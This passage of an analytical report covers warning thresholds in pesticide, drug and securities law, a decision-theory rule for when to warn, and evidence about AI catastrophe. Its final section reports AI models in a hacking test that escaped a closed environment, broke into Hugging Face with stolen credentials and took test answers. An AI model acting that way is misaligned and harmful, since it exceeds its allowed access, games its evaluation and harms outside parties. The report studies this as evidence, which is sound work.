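Durnell argued that the EPA might take years to respond to new evidence. The majority replied that manufacturers must report new information about harmful effects or face civil and criminal penalties. The EPA can demand more data and can require a new label at any time, and it must review each pesticide every 15 years. Anyone can petition the agency to act and go to court if it refuses.

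The history of glyphosate makes this answer less reassuring. The EPA has yet to replace the cancer finding that the Ninth Circuit set aside in 2022, and meanwhile Monsanto has had to leave a cancer warning off Roundup's label. So even after a court rejects the EPA's reasons for thinking a warning unnecessary, the label can still protect the manufacturer while the agency works out new reasons.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026), Durnell's lawyer, Ashley Keller, said at the oral argument that the FDA gets more rigorous data at the start than the EPA and changes labels more often, so consumers should not have less protection where the regulator knows less. Keller was arguing for his client, but the two agencies' powers do produce an odd result. Patients can sue over a brand-name drug label approved by the FDA, while pesticide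 users cannot sue over a label approved by the EPA, which by his account knows less.

The difference comes mainly from what manufacturers may do without permission. It would be unfair to make Monsanto pay for not printing a warning it was forbidden to print, but it could have applied for one. Under a test like the one in *Albrecht*, Monsanto would have had to show that it gave the EPA the evidence for a warning and that the agency refused. *Durnell* does not require this. A pesticide company that reports all its data and never proposes a warning now faces little legal risk over the label, even if its own scientists think a warning is justified.

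States may still restrict or ban a pesticide, as Kavanaugh noted. Missouri could therefore ban Roundup, but it cannot require a cancer warning on the label. Since a ban ordinarily needs better evidence than a warning, a state that is only moderately worried about a pesticide can no longer require the measure that best fits its evidence.

### The Roundup settlement

Bayer had faced about 200,000 Roundup claims by November 2026 and had set aside $16 billion for them (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*). Juries had heard only a couple of dozen cases, with mixed results. A Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion. In October, in the first verdict after *Durnell*, a Missouri jury sided with Bayer on claims of defective design, negligence and fraud, which do not depend on the label alone.

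On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a national settlement worth up to $7.25 billion over as many as 21 years. It covers Roundup users who already have non-Hodgkin lymphoma and those who develop it later. Average payments range from $10,000 for people diagnosed at 78 or older to $165,000 for workers with long exposure who developed an aggressive form before 60. Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer, and the terms did not require it to admit liability, according to Insurance Journal's *Bayer’s $7.25B Roundup Settlement Gets Initial OK From Judge* (2026).

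Bayer had proposed the deal in February, before the Supreme Court ruled. By the final approval, claimants who rejected it could no longer use their main legal argument, so even a small payment looked better. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who opposed the deal, complained that it bound future patients for decades while the product stayed on the market. Bayer has removed glyphosate from new versions of Roundup for home gardens, but farmers still use it.

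The settlement's treatment of people who are not yet ill is the hardest part to defend. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Judge Has ‘Grave Concerns’ About Missouri Roundup Deal* (2026) reports that Vince Chhabria, the federal judge overseeing thousands of Roundup cases, doubted that a Missouri court could bind former users in other states who have no cancer and so no reason to file a claim. Martin's *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval* (2026) reports that the settlement covers exposure before 17 February 2026 and that, at the start of December, opponents could still appeal.

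### What companies must tell investors

Securities law protects investors from losing money when a company misleads them. Its threshold is materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This test is easy to apply to last year's profits but harder to apply to events that may never happen.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude for the company. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger when it was, and shareholders who had sold before the merger became public sued. The Court rejected the company's argument that talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on the price and structure of the deal.

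Suppose a company gets 70 percent of its sales from one product, and there is a 10 percent chance that a safety problem will end those sales. The expected loss is 7 percent of all sales, which most investors would want to know about. If the product brought in only 1 percent of sales, the same 10 percent chance would matter far less, with an expected loss of 0.1 percent. The Court did not reduce materiality to such a calculation or set a numerical threshold, so companies have to use judgement.

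*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) applied the same approach to evidence of physical harm. Matrixx made about 70 percent of its sales from Zicam, a zinc-based cold remedy applied in the nose. Doctors and researchers had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx still forecast strong growth and called the suspected link "completely unfounded and misleading". When a television programme reported the cases in February 2004, the share price fell sharply.

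The justices unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that reports of side effects could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. Doctors and the FDA often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might too. A strict cut-off would also exclude rare but serious reactions, because it is hard to collect enough cases of them. Materiality depends on the source, content and context of the reports. Not every complaint is material, since people who take a popular drug will sometimes fall ill by coincidence. In this case, medical professionals had described several cases, there was a plausible biological explanation, and the company depended on the product.

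A fact can be material even if the hazard turns out not to exist, because fear alone can destroy a product's sales. Schachtman Law, a blog by a lawyer who defends companies, notes that Zicam users' injury claims fared poorly in court because they lacked suitable evidence of causation. Investors needed only to show that Matrixx had misled them about a danger to the business, while users had to show that the spray had damaged their noses.

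The duty has a large gap, however, because the rule that Matrixx allegedly broke forbids misleading statements but does not require companies to reveal every material fact. Matrixx would have been much harder to sue if it had said nothing about Zicam's safety or prospects. Separate rules require public companies, including public AI companies, to describe their main risks in regular filings. But many firms comply by listing everything that might go wrong, for much the same reason that Californian firms print needless cancer warnings.

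Pension funds that had invested in Bayer also sued over Roundup, alleging that the company had not adequately vetted the risks before it bought Monsanto. Bayer agreed to pay $38 million, which is just over 9 percent of the estimated maximum damages of $417 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bayer’s $38 Million Investor Settlement Teed Up for Final OK* (2025). Mealey's *Judge Approves $38M Deal In Securities Fraud Case Related To Roundup Herbicide* (2025) reports that a judge approved the settlement on 31 October 2025. The case concerned what Bayer had said about Monsanto's legal defences, so it did not depend on whether glyphosate causes cancer or whether the EPA had approved the label.

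### Who holds the evidence and who pays for delay

The manufacturer often learns of a problem first, but the three bodies of law give it very different reasons to act:

| | Brand-name medicines | Pesticides | Securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that triggers the duty | Reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant harm | Evidence of an unreasonable risk, as the EPA judges it | Facts important to a reasonable investor |
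| Who often has it first | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, which must report it to the EPA | The company |
| Who may change the warning first | The manufacturer or the FDA | The EPA, or the manufacturer with its approval | The company |
| Who pays for delay | Patients, and the manufacturer if they sue successfully | Mostly users, since *Durnell* | Investors, and the company if they sue successfully |

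Medicines law has the best arrangement of the three. It puts the duty to warn on the company that sees the reports, lets that company act at once and makes it liable if it waits too long. The regulator can still stop a warning that the evidence does not support. Lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to enforce the duty, and juries may be too ready to blame a drug for an illness with another cause. But under this arrangement, patients do not have to rely on the FDA to notice every problem in thousands of products.

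Securities law also penalises delay, but the money goes to people who bought or sold shares at the wrong price. Someone who lost their sense of smell after using a nasal spray gets nothing from an investor settlement, and few consumers see the warnings a company gives investors in its annual report. Current shareholders also bear part of the cost, though they may have known no more than the investors the company misled.

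Pesticide law penalizes manufacturers for hiding data. The penalties give them good reason to send the EPA a worrying study, but no reason to argue that the study justifies a warning. Congress could change that by allowing users to sue a company that had reasonable evidence of a serious hazard and never asked the EPA to approve a warning about it. This would not require letting each state write its own label.

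## Setting a threshold by weighing false alarms against missed hazards

"Reasonable evidence", "sufficient evidence" and "strong scientific consensus" are all standards for how much evidence is enough, but none includes an estimate of the harm its errors will cause. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate a threshold from the harm done by false alarms and missed hazards.

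### The basic rule

The calculation needs four quantities. The probability that the hazard is real is *p*, and *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody warns about it. A warning prevents only a share of that loss, *e*, and it has a cost, *C*, whether or not the hazard is real. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | The hazard is real | The hazard is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | C + (1 − e) × L | C |
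| Do not warn | L | 0 |

On average, warning costs C + p × (1 − e) × L, and staying silent costs p × L. Warning is the cheaper choice when

**p × L × e > C**

so the threshold is

**p = C ÷ (L × e)**

Suppose a solvent will do $1 billion of harm if it causes cancer, and a label would prevent 5 percent of that harm and cost $5 million. If the hazard is real, the label saves $50 million, ten times what it costs, so it is worth requiring if the probability that the solvent causes cancer is above 10 percent. An official who is 85 percent sure that the solvent is harmless should still require the label.

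The threshold moves a long way when any one of the figures changes:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 10 percent |
| The loss is $10 billion | 1 percent |
| The loss is $100 million | 100 percent |
| The label prevents 20 percent of the loss | 2.5 percent |
| The label prevents 1 percent of the loss | 50 percent |
| The label costs $500,000 | 1 percent |
| The label costs $20 million | 40 percent |

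No single level of proof is therefore right for every hazard. How much harm the warning prevents matters as much as the size of the danger. If the label prevented less than 0.5 percent of the loss, it would not be worth printing even if it were certain that the solvent caused cancer.

Meteorologists have used a simpler version for decades. They leave out *e* because they assume that anyone who takes the precaution avoids the whole loss. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, traces this version to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives an example in which a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10 percent.

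People ignore many warnings, and that complicates the cost side too. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, model a public that only partly complies. In their equations the people who ignore a warning don't pay for precautions either, so a fixed rate of compliance reduces the benefit and the cost equally and leaves the threshold where it was. Product warnings have costs of both kinds. The manufacturer pays for the labels, *F*, regardless of what anyone does, while only the people who stop using the product lose its benefits. If those benefits are worth *K* to all users together, and a share *e* of them stop, the threshold becomes:

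**p = F ÷ (e × L) + K ÷ L**

If labelling costs $5 million and the solvent is worth $40 million to its users, the threshold is 14 percent, with 10 points coming from the labelling costs and 4 from the value users lose when they stop using the solvent. A more frightening label makes more people stop, which lowers the 10 points but not the 4. Even a very effective label is therefore unjustified if the probability of a hazard is below 4 percent.

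If warnings had no downside, the threshold would be zero. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models when intelligence analysts should alert a government, therefore penalizes every alert. Without a penalty, an analyst would immediately warn of the worst possible crisis. Californian businesses are in nearly the same position, since Proposition 65 has no penalty for needless warnings.

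### Saccharin and aspirin

*Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019) points out that American warnings before saccharin's had covered things like sulphuric acid, insecticides and cigarettes, and that saccharin posed minimal dangers by comparison. But millions of people consumed it, so even a small risk to each could have added up to a large *L*. The only direct evidence of harm came from rats, and in 1977 nobody had a good reason to think that rats' bladders were a special case. A 10 or 20 percent probability that saccharin harmed people would have been a reasonable estimate, and the label had a low *C*. A ban had a much higher *C*, because dieters had no comparable sweetener to switch to.

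After aspartame came onto the market in 1981, people who gave up saccharin lost less, so the label did less harm. As toxicologists worked out why the rats developed tumours, the probability that saccharin caused cancer in people also fell, eventually much further than the harm from the label. The rule would then have called for removing the label, but there was no routine for doing so, which is harder to defend than the original decision. Congress had required the label by statute, so it stayed until Congress passed another statute in 2000.

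The government erred by delaying a warning label on aspirin. Public Citizen counted 175 deaths from Reye's syndrome while officials were still considering whether to make one compulsory. At $10 million per death, roughly the value American agencies use today, those deaths alone amount to a loss of $1.75 billion. If a label would have prevented a fifth of them and cost the industry $35 million, the threshold would be 10 percent, and the Surgeon General had judged in 1982 that the evidence already justified advising parents against aspirin. Publicity was reaching many parents anyway, so perhaps a label would have prevented only an additional 5 percent of the deaths. That would raise the threshold to 40 percent, which the evidence probably still met.

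Waiting for another study is sometimes better than deciding immediately, though the basic rule considers only warning now or never. In the solvent example, suppose that *p* is 20 percent, that the harm is spread evenly over 20 years, and that a one-year study would show whether the hazard is real. Warning now has an expected net benefit of $5 million. Waiting loses a twentieth of the benefit if the hazard is real but avoids the $5 million cost if it is not. Its expected net benefit is $8.5 million, before subtracting the cost of the study. Waiting is much harder to justify when the harm comes quickly, as it did with aspirin, or when no study is likely to settle the question. In the national security model, an alert that comes too late to act on counts as a missed one.

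### What readers understand by "probably carcinogenic"

A value for *e* has to come from evidence about how people respond to warnings, and their response depends partly on how they interpret the wording. Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, asked 76 graduate students of health management to place "probable" and "possible" human carcinogens on a scale from 0 percent (definitely does not cause cancer in humans) to 100 percent (definitely does). The average for "possible" was 43 percent. The average for "probable" was 60 percent among students who saw that word first and 70 percent among those who had just rated "possible".

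The students disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only three gave "possible" a figure between 31 and 49 percent, and the most common answers were round numbers, 50 for "possible" and 75 for "probable". Eleven rated a probable carcinogen no higher than a possible one, although IARC uses "probably" for the stronger evidence. A term conveys very little about *p* if readers take it to mean anything from unlikely to certain.

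Explaining the terms seems to help less than one would hope. Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2020), in *Framing effects in risk communication messages*, showed people IARC's press release on mobile phones and cancer, either as issued or with added text presenting it as a hazard identification or as a risk assessment. The hazard text reduced the number of people who mistook the release for a risk assessment, but it did not change how risky they thought phones were. Whichever version they read, people who believed IARC had only identified a hazard perceived less risk.

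In a related experiment, *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception*, 629 people read the original release or one of two versions written to limit what the possible cancer risk referred to. Perceived risk rose in all three groups, according to a summary by Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, titled *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields*. Careful qualifications improve accuracy, but regulators shouldn't count on them to offset the alarm that the word "cancer" causes.

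Many people also treat weak evidence as settled when there is no warning label. Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the uncertainties*, surveyed 1,520 Swedes about factors for which the evidence of a cancer risk is limited or inconclusive. Half said that burnt food increases the risk of cancer, and 63 percent said the same of food additives, although they could have answered "Do not know". University graduates were more likely than others to say that burnt food increases the risk, so more education does not obviously make people better at telling a suspected hazard from an established one.

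### How much harm a warning prevents

The best measurements of warnings' effects come from products whose dangers are in little doubt. In a trial with 400 adults, people who saw health warnings on sugary drinks bought about 110 calories' worth, 23 percent less than the 143 bought by people who did not, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Health warning labels reduce purchases of sugary beverages*. When a hospital cafeteria in Massachusetts tried labels with pictures, the share of sugary drinks among those sold fell by 14.8 percent, and customers mostly bought water instead, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Graphic Warning Labels Linked to Reduced Sugary Drink Purchases*.

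These figures are probably close to the upper limit for a disputed chemical, and they measure purchases over a short period, not illness over a lifetime. *The effectiveness of alcohol label information for increasing knowledge and awareness*, a research review, notes that most studies test only one or a few exposures. The effect may fade as people get used to the labels, or it may take repeated exposure to build up. *Consumers’ Attitudes and Preferences Towards Ingredients List, Nutrition Information and Health Warning* found that, outside the laboratory, many drinkers report paying little attention to health warnings. Financial warnings are not much more effective. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Don’t look here* describes an experiment in which warnings on investment prospectuses raised perceived risk by about 5 percent and made people 12 percent less inclined to look for more information.

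So the 5 percent in the solvent example is a reasonable guess, but 1 percent or 15 percent would not be surprising. The threshold would be 50 percent if the figure were 1 percent, and about 3 percent if it were 15 percent. Legislators argue for years about *p* and hardly ever measure *e*, although a trial of a few weeks can at least narrow the range for *e*.

A warning can reduce harm far more by leading manufacturers to change their products than by changing what consumers choose. In 2003 the FDA required food labels to state the amount of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Robinson and colleagues describe this as a warning in practice, because campaigns had taught the public that trans fat was bad. The FDA assumed that shoppers would cut their intake by 0.1 percent and that margarine makers would remove a tenth of the trans fat from their products. Consumption fell by about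 78 percent by 2012, though lawsuits, local bans and new research also contributed. One reason for the large drop is that the first firm to remove the ingredient takes customers from its competitors, which then have to follow.

Even on cautious assumptions, the FDA expected the label to bring health benefits of $13 billion to $27 billion over 20 years, at a cost of $139 million to $275 million. With the lowest benefit and the highest cost, the label was worth requiring if the probability of harm was above about 2 percent. The FDA did not count any loss of taste or texture, but including it is very unlikely to have reversed the result.

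A warning can also do net harm, in which case *e* is negative. In 2001 the FDA advised women of childbearing age to avoid a few kinds of high-mercury fish, because mercury can damage a child's developing brain, but noted that other seafood was good for them. Robinson and colleagues cite a study of supermarket purchases, which found that the targeted households bought less fish of every kind. They took in less mercury but also less of the fatty acids that protect the heart and help the brain develop. The study estimated a net loss of about $30 per household, whereas switching to low-mercury fish would have gained each household about $587. No probability of harm could justify a warning that people respond to in that way, even if it is accurate. The remedy was to rewrite the warning, which the FDA and EPA did in 2017 with a simple chart of which fish to eat and how often.

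### Warning fatigue

Every warning competes with the others for attention. Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, sent public health messages to doctors, pharmacists and other health workers near Seattle and telephoned them five to ten days later. For each additional message a week from the local health department, the odds that they could recall the test message fell by 41 percent. One extra message a week would therefore lower a 60 percent chance of recall to about 47 percent. The researchers did not set how many other messages people received, and the estimated drop in odds is uncertain, with a range from 13 to 61 percent.

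Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found something similar in the records of 112 clinicians in New York who had received more than 1.2 million computer reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders about the same patient rose. But newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time. This suggests that the problem is too many warnings, and too many uninformative ones, rather than old warnings, so reducing the number of labels would help more than redesigning them.

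Both studies are of professionals at work, and nobody has measured the same effect in shoppers as precisely. If shoppers are affected too, the cost of a new warning includes the harm that results when it draws attention away from existing warnings. For example, if existing labels prevent $2 billion of harm and one more label makes them 0.1 percent less effective, the new label costs an additional $2 million. In the solvent example, this would raise the threshold from 10 to 14 percent.

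The best threshold is higher still if false alarms make people stop complying. In the weather model, if a precaution costs a tenth of the loss and forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the best threshold is 10 percent when everyone always complies. It rises to about 37 percent if the share of people who comply equals the share of past warnings that came true. The true relationship is unlikely to be that simple, but tornado deaths do rise with the false-alarm ratio, which is evidence of an effect of this kind.

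Robinson and colleagues argue that the main failure of modern warnings is that most are about real but small dangers, not that they are false alarms. They compare this to an alarm that sounds the same for a puppy as for a wolf. Puppies do bite, but they are so common and so mild that people soon ignore the alarm, even when a wolf comes. California requires a cancer warning at a lifetime risk of one in 100,000, while the cancer risk from smoking is more than 10,000 times as high. A product with either risk could carry much the same warning.

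Their best evidence is a survey that Viscusi ran in Illinois in the 1980s, using the Proposition 65 wording with the state's name changed. When people imagined the warning on a box of breakfast cereal, 69 percent thought it implied the same risk as the first American cigarette warning. On a scale of risks, 35 percent placed the cereal between one pack of cigarettes and five, and only 21 percent placed it below one can of saccharin-sweetened cola.

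People in the survey overreacted to a warning, whereas people in the wolf-or-puppy story ignore one. Robinson and colleagues think both happen, depending on whether people notice the label. In either case, shoppers don't learn which products are dangerous. The explanation is plausible, and it implies that a survey in which everyone has to read the warning will overstate its effect in a shop.

Their remedy is to match the strength of a warning to the size of the risk. Research on food packaging provides some support for this. *Varying the Number of FOP Warnings* found that consumers correctly perceived and used differences in the number of warning symbols on a package. But grading warnings by risk requires an estimate of the risk, which many chemicals still lack.

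### Whose values set the threshold

The rule separates the factual question of how likely the hazard is from the question of how bad each error would be. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can keep to the factual question. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they cannot, because no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison takes more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

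Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. A single finding can inform many decisions, and an error would do different harm in each, so no scientist could choose one level of proof to suit them all. The case of glyphosate supports him, because a home gardener, a farmer and a judge need different amounts of evidence, and a single verdict of "carcinogenic" cannot serve all three.

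Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15 percent must already have accepted the hypothesis that 15 percent is the right figure. This argument is not very convincing on its own, because people can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a statement about it.

Heather Douglas made a stronger case in 2000 by looking at what toxicologists do long before they report anything. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who calls all the borderline slides malignant will produce more false alarms, while one who calls them benign will miss more hazards. Douglas concluded that scientists have to consider the consequences of error when they make such choices, though she did not think values could ever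 replace evidence.

The pathologist could record one slide as borderline, but a cancer study involves hundreds of similar choices, such as which strain of rat to use, which animals to exclude and which statistical test to apply. Researchers cannot leave all of them open. So Douglas seems right about how the evidence is produced, and Jeffrey about what a regulator should ask for at the end.

A warning rule risks counting the same caution twice, once in the scientists' estimate and again in the legal threshold. When OEHHA calculated glyphosate's potency, it chose the most sensitive adequate study and then the cautious end of the statistical range. Suppose similar choices lead scientists to report a probability of 15 percent when their best estimate is 5 percent. A legislature that has set its threshold at 10 percent because missed hazards can do serious harm will then require a warning at half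 the probability it intended. Scientists can prevent this by reporting a best estimate along with the cautious one.

### Weak and strong precaution

Many laws rely on the precautionary principle instead of a calculation, but versions of the principle have little in common. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out a threshold of 100 percent but allows almost any other.

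The Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity. It sets a low threshold for *p* and leaves *C* out of the rule.

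The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the weak version of the precautionary principle is a truism and the strong version is impossible to follow. Precautions can also cause harm. A warning about mercury in fish can deprive children of nutrients, and a ban on nitrites can cause botulism. A principle that forbids every threat of harm therefore forbids the precaution as well as the activity. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people fear the more vivid danger and overlook the other.

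Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) gives the most careful answer to this. Steel says that anyone applying the principle must specify how serious the harm is, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same standard must not also count against it. Among consistent precautions, one should choose those with the fewest harmful side effects.

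If "a scientifically plausible cause of serious illness" was enough to justify acting against saccharin in 1977, it was also enough to justify acting against a ban, since many people would have gone back to sugar and obesity causes serious illness. A warning label is much less open to this objection because it leaves diabetics and dieters free to choose. Steel's version therefore still permits some precautions, and it does not require anyone to put a number on *p*. But somebody still has to set the threshold by deciding what counts as plausible. EU judges exclude "purely hypothetical" risks but have not defined that limit either.

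### Very large losses

The rule gives sensible answers for solvents but much stranger ones for catastrophes. If the label still costs $5 million and its effect is still 5 percent, the threshold for a $1 trillion loss is one in 10,000. If the loss is the death of everyone alive, valued at $10 million each, the threshold is about one in 800 million, even without counting future generations.

At that level evidence hardly matters, because nobody can rule out a frightening story with such confidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with an unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. However unlikely the victim thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the expected value favourable. A government that followed the rule literally would have to warn about every imaginable catastrophe. It would also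 have to consider the similarly remote chance that a warning would cause a catastrophe, for instance by distracting people from a real one, and it could not tell which chance was larger.

Part of the trouble comes from holding *e* at 5 percent for every hazard, when people can avoid a solvent but often cannot avoid a catastrophe. Suppose the dam sealant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding a city, at a cost of $20 billion. A warning to engineers, who can buy a different sealant, might prevent half of the expected loss, so its threshold is one in 2,000 and the warning is justified. A warning to residents, few of whom will move house, might prevent only 1 percent, so its threshold is one in 40 and the warning is not justified. In this case, warning people who can act makes more difference than improving the estimate of *p*.

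One way to stop a large *L* from outweighing everything else is to ignore probabilities below some minimum, such as one in 100,000. This is simple, and most people do it anyway, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and small risks add up. If a thousand independent hazards each have exactly that minimum probability, the chance that at least one is real is about 1 percent.

Another option is to cap *L*. This keeps the threshold from approaching zero, but it treats a disaster that kills a billion people as no worse than one that kills far fewer, which is hard to defend except as a convenience.

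A better approach is to require some positive evidence before starting the calculation, such as a mechanism that specialists find credible, an experiment or a near miss. This excludes the mugger's promise, which nobody can check, but not an engineer's analysis of the dam. The weakness of this approach is that a new hazard may leave no evidence until it is too late, so evidence has to include well-supported reasoning as well as past harm.

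### When nobody agrees on the probability

Experts may also disagree so much that *p* has no accepted value. Suppose one expert puts it at 0.1 percent and another at 30 percent. Their simple average is about 15 percent, which is above the solvent's threshold of 10 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another standard method, gives about 2 percent, which is far below it. Whether to require a warning therefore depends on the formula, and the evidence about the solvent gives no reason to choose one formula over the other.

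*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) examines such formulas for deciding whether to send a possibly faulty answer for review. When the burden of a review is exactly half the loss it prevents, four of the formulas it compares lead to the same decision. The burden of a warning is usually small compared with the harm at stake, so warning thresholds are usually far from one half, and at such thresholds the formulas can lead to different decisions.

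Some decision theorists would leave *p* out altogether and apply the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For the solvent, the worst outcome is a loss of $955 million with a label and $1 billion without one, so maximin favours the label. It does so whenever L × e is greater than C, which is the same as treating the hazard as certain. Sunstein criticises precaution but accepts something like this rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

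Minimax regret is slightly less demanding. It compares the regret from each mistake, which is $5 million for a needless label and $45 million for a missing one. It supports a warning whenever the harm prevented is more than twice the cost. But both rules give the same answer for an invented hazard as for one that most toxicologists suspect, so they are usable only if some credible evidence is required first.

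It is often enough to calculate the threshold and ask whether *p* is plausibly above it. Economists call this a break-even analysis. Nobody had to know the exact probability that trans fats cause heart disease to see that it was above 2 percent. The method fails only when the threshold falls inside the range that experts dispute, and then a choice of several measures can help. Suppose that making the solvent's manufacturer publish its test results would cost $200,000 and prevent 0.5 percent of the harm, while a ban would cost $400 million and prevent 95 percent:

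| Probability that the hazard is real | Best single measure |
|---|---|
| Below 4 percent | None |
| 4 to about 11 percent | Publish the test results |
| About 11 to 44 percent | Label |
| Above about 44 percent | Ban |

If one expert puts the probability at 12 percent and another puts it at 40 percent, they disagree strongly about the science, but on these figures both should choose the label.

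## What kinds of evidence exist about AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe run from below 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. Experts who disagree about a solvent's risk may still put it on the same side of a warning threshold, but that is much less likely when estimates differ this widely. "Catastrophe" covers disasters in which AI kills a large share of humanity or people permanently lose control of AI systems. People might cause one by using AI to make weapons, or AI systems might cause one without anyone directing them.

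More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report describes an "evidence dilemma": AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The dilemma resembles the choice between false alarms and missed hazards, but early action can fail even if the hazard is real, because a government may choose the wrong precaution.

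No official panel has graded the evidence on AI catastrophe. The grades below are this report's own analysis using IARC's terms, and a real panel could reasonably disagree with them. They concern the hazard (whether AI could cause a catastrophe) rather than the risk (how likely it is to cause one).

### Harm that has already happened

The best-documented incident began as a test of how well AI models could hack. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had reduced its models' usual refusals for the test. In July 2026 it disclosed that a combination of the models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

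The test environment had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to reach a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, broke in using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws, and took the answers from its production database. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

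The breach is good evidence that AI systems can get out of a closed environment and attack a target that nobody chose for them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had told the models to hack and switched off safeguards, much as toxicologists give rats far higher doses of a chemical than people encounter. OpenAI says the models were fixated on a narrow testing goal.

Among more familiar harms, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and that criminal and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks, though systematic data on how often AI-generated content causes harm are scarce. Lists of incidents do not fill this gap. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), for example, covers a product launch. It is an entry in a monitor that sorts news stories into incidents and hazards, so counting such entries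 partly measures what journalists write about.

A panel using IARC's categories would probably find sufficient evidence that AI causes serious harm. It would have to call the evidence for catastrophe inadequate, because IARC's human evidence comes from people who developed the disease, and no AI catastrophe has happened. There is therefore no base rate, or past frequency, from which to estimate the chance of one. The absence of a catastrophe so far is not very reassuring either, because most of the record comes from systems much weaker than today's, and even if the yearly chance were 10 percent, there would be a 73 percent chance of three years without one.

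### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models test them before release to see whether they could help someone do great harm. In 2025, several of these companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Among specialised biological AI tools, 23 percent of the best-performing have a high potential for misuse, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the international review.

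The evidence that AI models could help novices make biological weapons is limited at best. A "could not rule out" finding does not show that a model provides such help. A similar finding was enough for the EU to ban titanium dioxide from food, but a classification panel requires evidence of harm. It would want to know whether novices with a model get further than novices without one, and whether they could obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold novices back.

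The evidence on hacking is much stronger. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, and that no model had yet completed a similar exercise on industrial control equipment.

By September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what the company calls the "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes outside tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model found and exploited several unknown vulnerabilities,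 some in widely used software, but it failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none of the hardest.

A panel could fairly call this sufficient evidence that AI can break into protected systems. It is only limited evidence of catastrophe. Killing a large share of humanity this way would require disabling services such as power and water for a long time in many countries, and no test has demonstrated anything close to that.

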